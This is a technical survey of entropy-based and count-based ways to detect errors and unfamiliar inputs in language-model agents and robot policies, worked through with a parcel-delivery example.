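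A language-model agent's action has a series of entropies, one per token. The same action can be worded in many ways, so these entropies mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about what to do. Plaut notes that developers don't publish the training data of most language models, so engineers usually can't compute visitation counts.

### Token entropy

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the state at each token as the prompt plus the response so far.

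Suppose an email asks the assistant to send parcel A17 to Meyer, and the assistant writes this call:

`deliver(parcel="A17", room="214")`

The agent hasn't looked Meyer up in the staff directory. It assigns a probability of 40% to room 214, 30% to 241, 20% to 124 and 10% to 412.

| Part of the call | Tokens | Entropy per token, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| `deliver(parcel="` | 4 | 0.01 |
| `A17` | 1 | 0.01 |
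| `", room="` | 3 | 0.01 |
| `214` | 1 | 1.28 |
| `")` | 1 | 0.01 |

The mean over the ten tokens is 0.14 nats and the maximum is 1.28. Thirty more formatting tokens at 0.01 nats each would lower the mean to 0.04 without changing the maximum or the uncertainty about the room.

But the maximum entropy can fall on a token that doesn't matter. If the call includes a note to the recipient, entropy may be higher for the choice between "Hello", "Dear" and "Hi" than for the choice of room.

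The maximum token entropy also depends on how the software splits text into tokens. If each digit is a separate token, the first digit of the room number is 2 with 70% probability, 1 with 20% and 4 with 10%, so its entropy is 0.80 nats. After a 2, the second digit has an entropy of 0.68 nats, and the third is certain. The maximum is 0.80 nats instead of 1.28, even though the uncertainty about the room is the same. Adding the entropies of the three digits in each sampled call and averaging the sums over many calls gives 1.28 again.

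Many agents write out some reasoning before a tool call, and a guess can occur there. If the assistant guesses in its reasoning that "Meyer's office is room 214" and then copies the number into the call, the copy has almost no entropy. Engineers could therefore also compute entropy over the reasoning and record it separately for each argument of the call. None of the studies below tests such a score on tool calls.

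Averaging only the highest entropies is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. In *EAGER*, Scalena, Zotos and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 4B, a small open reasoning model, 32 times on each problem from five benchmarks in maths, science and coding. For each solution they averaged the entropies at or above the 99.9th percentile, or about the ten highest in a solution of 10,000 tokens. This average had a correlation of about −0.55 with the share of correct solutions, so it accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in that share between problems. The result is evidence about difficulty and error, not novelty, since a familiar kind of problem can still be hard.

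To save computation, entropy was calculated from only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. This caps the entropy at ln 20, or 3.00 nats, so it isn't directly comparable with entropy over the whole vocabulary.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed computing entropy over the meanings of several answers instead of their wording. For the question "Where is Meyer's office?", the method works like this:

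1. Ask the model the same question ten times, sampling a new answer each time.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. A second language model, or a smaller model built for the purpose, judges whether each answer implies the other. "Meyer is in 214" and "You'll find Meyer in room 214" imply each other. "Meyer is on the second floor" doesn't imply either of them.
3. Put answers that imply each other into the same cluster.
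4. Work out each cluster's probability. The standard version uses the probabilities that the model gave to the answers. A simpler version, for models that don't reveal these, uses the share of answers in each cluster.
5. Compute the Shannon entropy of the cluster probabilities.

Suppose the ten answers all have different wording, but seven mean room 214, two mean 241 and one means 124. With the simpler version, the semantic entropy is

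−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Treating every string as a separate answer would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten answers meant room 214, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over strings would still be 2.30 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and maths problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations, it had an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the strings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no training examples. However, the test measured how well each method detected wrong answers, not whether the questions were unfamiliar to the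 model.

For longer texts, the method splits the text into separate claims and, for each claim, has a model write questions that the claim would answer. It then samples new answers to them. Farquhar and colleagues used this version on 150 claims from biographies of 21 people. Engineers could perhaps split an agent's plan into steps in the same way.

The method targets answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It can't detect an error the model makes consistently. If Meyer moved to room 305 last week and the model answers 214 all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero even though the parcel goes to the wrong room.

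Ten samples can also miss an occasional error. If the model gives a wrong room 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten answers will include it.

Clustering can fail too. In one example from the paper, some answers gave a television service's full launch date and others only the year. The method put these in different clusters and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. For tool calls, engineers could replace the clustering model with a program that compares the arguments, so that two calls count as equal if they send the same parcel to the same room. The software must not carry out the sampled calls. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test this approach.

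Semantic entropy also ignores how far apart the meanings are. If half the answers are room 214 and half are room 216 next door, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as if the second half were a room in another building. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, instead turn each answer into a vector and average the distances between all pairs. With two equal groups of identical answers, this average is half the distance between the groups, so a distance of 0.1 gives 0.05 and a distance of 0.8 gives 0.40. However, they tested the measure for regulating a model's training, not as an alarm.

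### How training after the base model changes the probabilities

Developers first train a base model to continue ordinary text. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations, and often add reinforcement learning. These later stages change the model's output probabilities and therefore every score computed from them.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives 80% probability are correct. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), Plaut and colleagues tested the calibration of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered with a letter, and the researchers recorded the probability of the most likely letter.

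The base models were well calibrated, but the chat models, even the most capable ones, were not. In both groups, though, answers with a higher maximum probability were more likely to be correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. Plaut illustrates how both can be true with a hypothetical model that assigns 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Its probabilities are badly calibrated if many answers are wrong, but a threshold of 0.85 separates right from wrong perfectly. A threshold of 0.5, which might seem natural, would not flag any answers.

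Engineers can use a chat model's probabilities to rank its answers, provided they set the threshold from that model's own scores. The evidence comes from standalone multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, and Plaut acknowledges that people use agents differently.

Because the probabilities retained this information, Plaut and other colleagues guessed that a prompt alone might get agents to act on their uncertainty. They gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools and told them to quit if, for example, they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that a general reminder to be safe might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this or measure whether the agents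 quit more often in unfamiliar tasks.

Reinforcement learning can change the probabilities much more. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that this training often leads to entropy collapse, a rapid fall in the average token entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent therefore tried fewer alternatives and was less likely to find better ones.

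*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites an earlier finding that performance R rises as entropy H falls:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants. As H approaches zero, exp(H) approaches 1 and the gains run out. In the search agent's run, exp(H) fell from 1.21 to 1.07. If the formula applied to this agent, it would have used up about 65% of the improvement it could get from lowering its entropy.

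The easiest case for an alarm is when every entropy shrinks by the same factor. A threshold of 0.30 nats set before the run would then have to drop to 0.11, but the agent's responses would still rank in the same order by entropy.

The ranking may get worse too. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training with verifiable rewards can make models overconfident, usually more so as entropy collapses further. Adding an entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence. The paper also reports that the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses narrowed, which would make errors harder to detect. Plaut's encouraging result for chat models may therefore not hold for models that have had heavy reinforcement learning.

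*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that existing remedies for entropy collapse can cause an entropy explosion, in which the model's choices become so random that learning is unstable. Because retraining can shift entropy in either direction, engineers should set a new threshold after any retraining, as with other policies. However, they may not know when a provider has retrained a model that it hosts.

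*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* estimated a model's average entropy on its training questions and found that the estimate also held well for test questions the model hadn't trained on. If the two averages are nearly equal, a novelty detector can't use average entropy to tell which set the model trained on. The test questions were probably similar to the training questions, though, so entropy could still be higher on a completely different task.

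### What a visitation count could mean

Counts for a language-model agent can measure at least two things: how often something appears in the training text, and how many similar tasks the agent has handled before. The papers *CDE* and *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* apply counts to language models, but only to encourage exploration during training. The alarms below are proposals, and none of the 2026 studies in this section tests them.

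If a developer has published a model's training text, engineers can search it. Nearly every email of more than a few words is unique, so counting whole requests has the same problem as counting whole camera images. It is more practical to count smaller items, such as documents that mention both a particular drug and a particular disease, or pieces of code that call a particular tool. A well-known programming library might appear thousands of times, while the building's `deliver` command might not appear at all.

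A count of zero in the training text doesn't always mean the agent is likely to fail. The text contains nothing about Meyer's office, but the assistant can look it up in the staff directory and read the answer in its prompt. Similarly, it can use `deliver` if the prompt explains how. Counts in the training text should therefore be more useful for questions the model answers from memory than for tasks where it looks things up. Even a complete copy of the text may leave out the tasks the model practised during reinforcement learning.

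Engineers could compute counts from the agent's own log, which is available even if the training data is private. They could turn each past request into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The count for a new request would be the number of past requests whose vectors are close enough to its own. An embedding can place "send this to Meyer today" very near "don't send this to Meyer today", so it would be safer to count only past requests that also match the new one in the tool and the types of its arguments.

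The table gives invented values for four requests.

| Request | Similar past requests | Highest token entropy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parcel for Lee | 1,200 | 0.05 | Nothing unusual |
| A parcel for Meyer, a name that two people share | 1,200 | 0.69 | It goes to the wrong Meyer |
| A frozen sample for the cold store | 0 | 0.05 | It thaws while the robot makes other deliveries |
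| A parcel for Okafor, who changed offices this morning | 1,200 | 0.05 | It goes to the old office |

The count singles out the frozen sample and the entropy singles out Meyer. Neither detects that Okafor has moved.

A count of logged requests means something different from a count of training visits. Unless the developers train the model on the log, its weights are the same after a thousand similar requests as after one, so the count shows only that the whole system has handled such requests before. Those requests may all have gone badly, like the robot's many visits to the storeroom, so engineers should count only the ones with a confirmed good outcome. They should also start a new count when they change the model.

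A high count also gives little protection against deliberate attacks. Plaut regards jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, as a kind of distribution shift. But an attacker who knows what the assistant usually receives can imitate an ordinary delivery request and hide an instruction in it.

Engineers can test a count built from logs in the same way as the robot's counts, by rebuilding it without one familiar tool. This test shows only that the count works as intended. To find out whether entropy responds to novelty, they would need a model whose fine-tuning data they control. They could fine-tune one copy with the tool and one without it, then compare their entropies on the same requests. Recording which calls were correct would help them distinguish the effect of novelty from that of error.

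### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and the maximum token entropy in one score. They first collect the token entropies from a set of calibration answers. F(z) is the share of those entropies that are at or below z. A new answer with mean entropy h̄ and maximum entropy h_max gets the Calibrated Entropy Score

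√(F(h̄) · F(h_max))

In the call for Meyer's parcel, h̄ is 0.14 and h_max is 1.28. If 90% of the calibration tokens have an entropy of at most 0.14 and 98% have at most 1.28, the score is √(0.90 × 0.98), or 0.94. A supervised version calibrates only on answers that a judge marked correct, and an unsupervised version uses all answers.

The maximum token entropy contributes less to the score in longer answers. If the entropies of a correct answer's tokens are independent draws from the calibration distribution, as the theory behind the score assumes, the median F(h_max) for a correct answer is 0.87 with 5 tokens and 0.993 with 100. With 100 tokens, the factor F(h_max) is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

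The researchers tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers per model on each set. A language model judged which answers were wrong, so the test measures how well the scores detect errors. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the eight sets for two of the models. Length-normalised entropy is a simpler score that doesn't use the maximum.

| Model | Calibrated Entropy Score, unsupervised | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy |
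|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.57 to 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.78 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.65 |

The new score had a higher AUROC than length-normalised entropy on five of the eight sets for each model, but never by more than about 0.02. The AUROCs may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same answers for calibration and testing.

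With GPT-4o mini, semantic entropy did worse than length-normalised entropy on all eight sets and scored far below the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. The two papers used different models, questions and judges, so engineers can't assume that semantic entropy, which takes more compute, will do better on their own agent.

Villani and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't detect confident errors and loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens. The second limit matters for agents because a tool call such as "stop" or "open door 3" may be shorter than that.

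### Robots that write their movements as tokens

Some robot models produce their movements as tokens, much as a language model produces words. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on one of these models, OpenVLA, in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated handling tasks. The robot succeeded in 51% of its attempts.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed attempts that raised an alarm and the share of successful attempts that didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Unseen tasks are those the researchers left out when they fitted the detectors.

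| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| RND | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Token entropy was no better than guessing. *SAFE* had also found that token uncertainty predicted robot failures poorly, possibly because tokens for nearly identical movements, such as 10 and 11 millimetres to the left, raise the entropy as duplicate actions do in ProcGen. Semantic entropy solves this problem for sentences. But a score that sampled ten movements and grouped similar ones reached only 0.55 on seen tasks and 0.57 on unseen ones, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

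Hide-and-Seek trains a small network on the robot model's hidden features, using only whether each attempt succeeded or failed. For each pair of a failed and a successful attempt, training pushes the network's highest score in the failed attempt above its highest score in the successful one. Training also finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed attempt and pushes the average score after that rise above the average before it. The network can thus learn when an attempt went wrong without anyone labeling that moment.

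The result supports collecting examples of failure where engineers can. Like Römer and colleagues' test, it measures how well a detector predicts failure, so it provides little evidence about how well a detector recognises novelty. Nearest neighbours, the method in the table most like a visitation count, did far better than entropy. But Park and colleagues had also given the novelty detectors examples of failed attempts, so the nearest-neighbour score doesn't come from familiarity alone.

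### Uncertainty that gets lost between steps

An agent can treat an early guess as a fact in later steps. If it concludes in one step that Meyer is probably in room 214 but passes on only "214", it has no reason to check the answer in the next step. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by passing on the competing answers and their probabilities, along with some of the model's hidden features.

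They first tested whether hidden features help to detect wrong answers at all. Agents using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 1,024 questions in each of three settings, with up to six steps of searching and reasoning. A small network, the reader, estimated the risk of error from the hidden features and token probabilities at each step. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

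| Score | HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.660 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.830 | 0.692 |
| Trained reader | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.719 |

Token entropy needed no training and did much better here than on the robots. Semantic entropy added 0.03 to 0.04 but required ten sampled runs per question. The reader was trained on 512 questions with known outcomes in each setting. Its test questions came from the same dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform on unfamiliar ones.

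The second experiment tested what happens when new evidence arrives. LProp updates the probability of each answer i as

wᵢ ∝ ((1 − α)bᵢ + αpᵢ) · exp(ρᵢ)

where bᵢ is the probability from the earlier step, pᵢ is the probability based on the new evidence, and α sets how much weight the new evidence gets. The correction ρᵢ comes from a trained network that uses the hidden features. Suppose the earlier step gave 70% to room 214 and 30% to room 216, and a newer directory gives 20% and 80%. With α = 0.5 and no correction, the result is 45% and 55%, so the assistant switches to room 216 but remains quite uncertain. An agent that had received only "214" would have no record of the alternative.

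The researchers compared LProp with four other ways of tracking uncertainty across steps, using four sets of questions and two models. LProp had the highest accuracy and AUROC in all eight settings, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.85. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Qwen3-8B answered 83.1% correctly with LProp and 78.7% with the best alternative. Each method's AUROC measures how well it detected errors in its own final answers, so the methods weren't all tested on the same errors.

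These tests again measure error. In most cases, the steps were also artificial. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers cut each passage into three parts, gave the first to one step and revealed the other two later. LProp needs access to the model's hidden states, so it can't be used with models that return only text or token probabilities. On the open-ended questions, it can choose only among the answers that the first step proposed, so if Meyer's real room isn't among them, later evidence can't add it.
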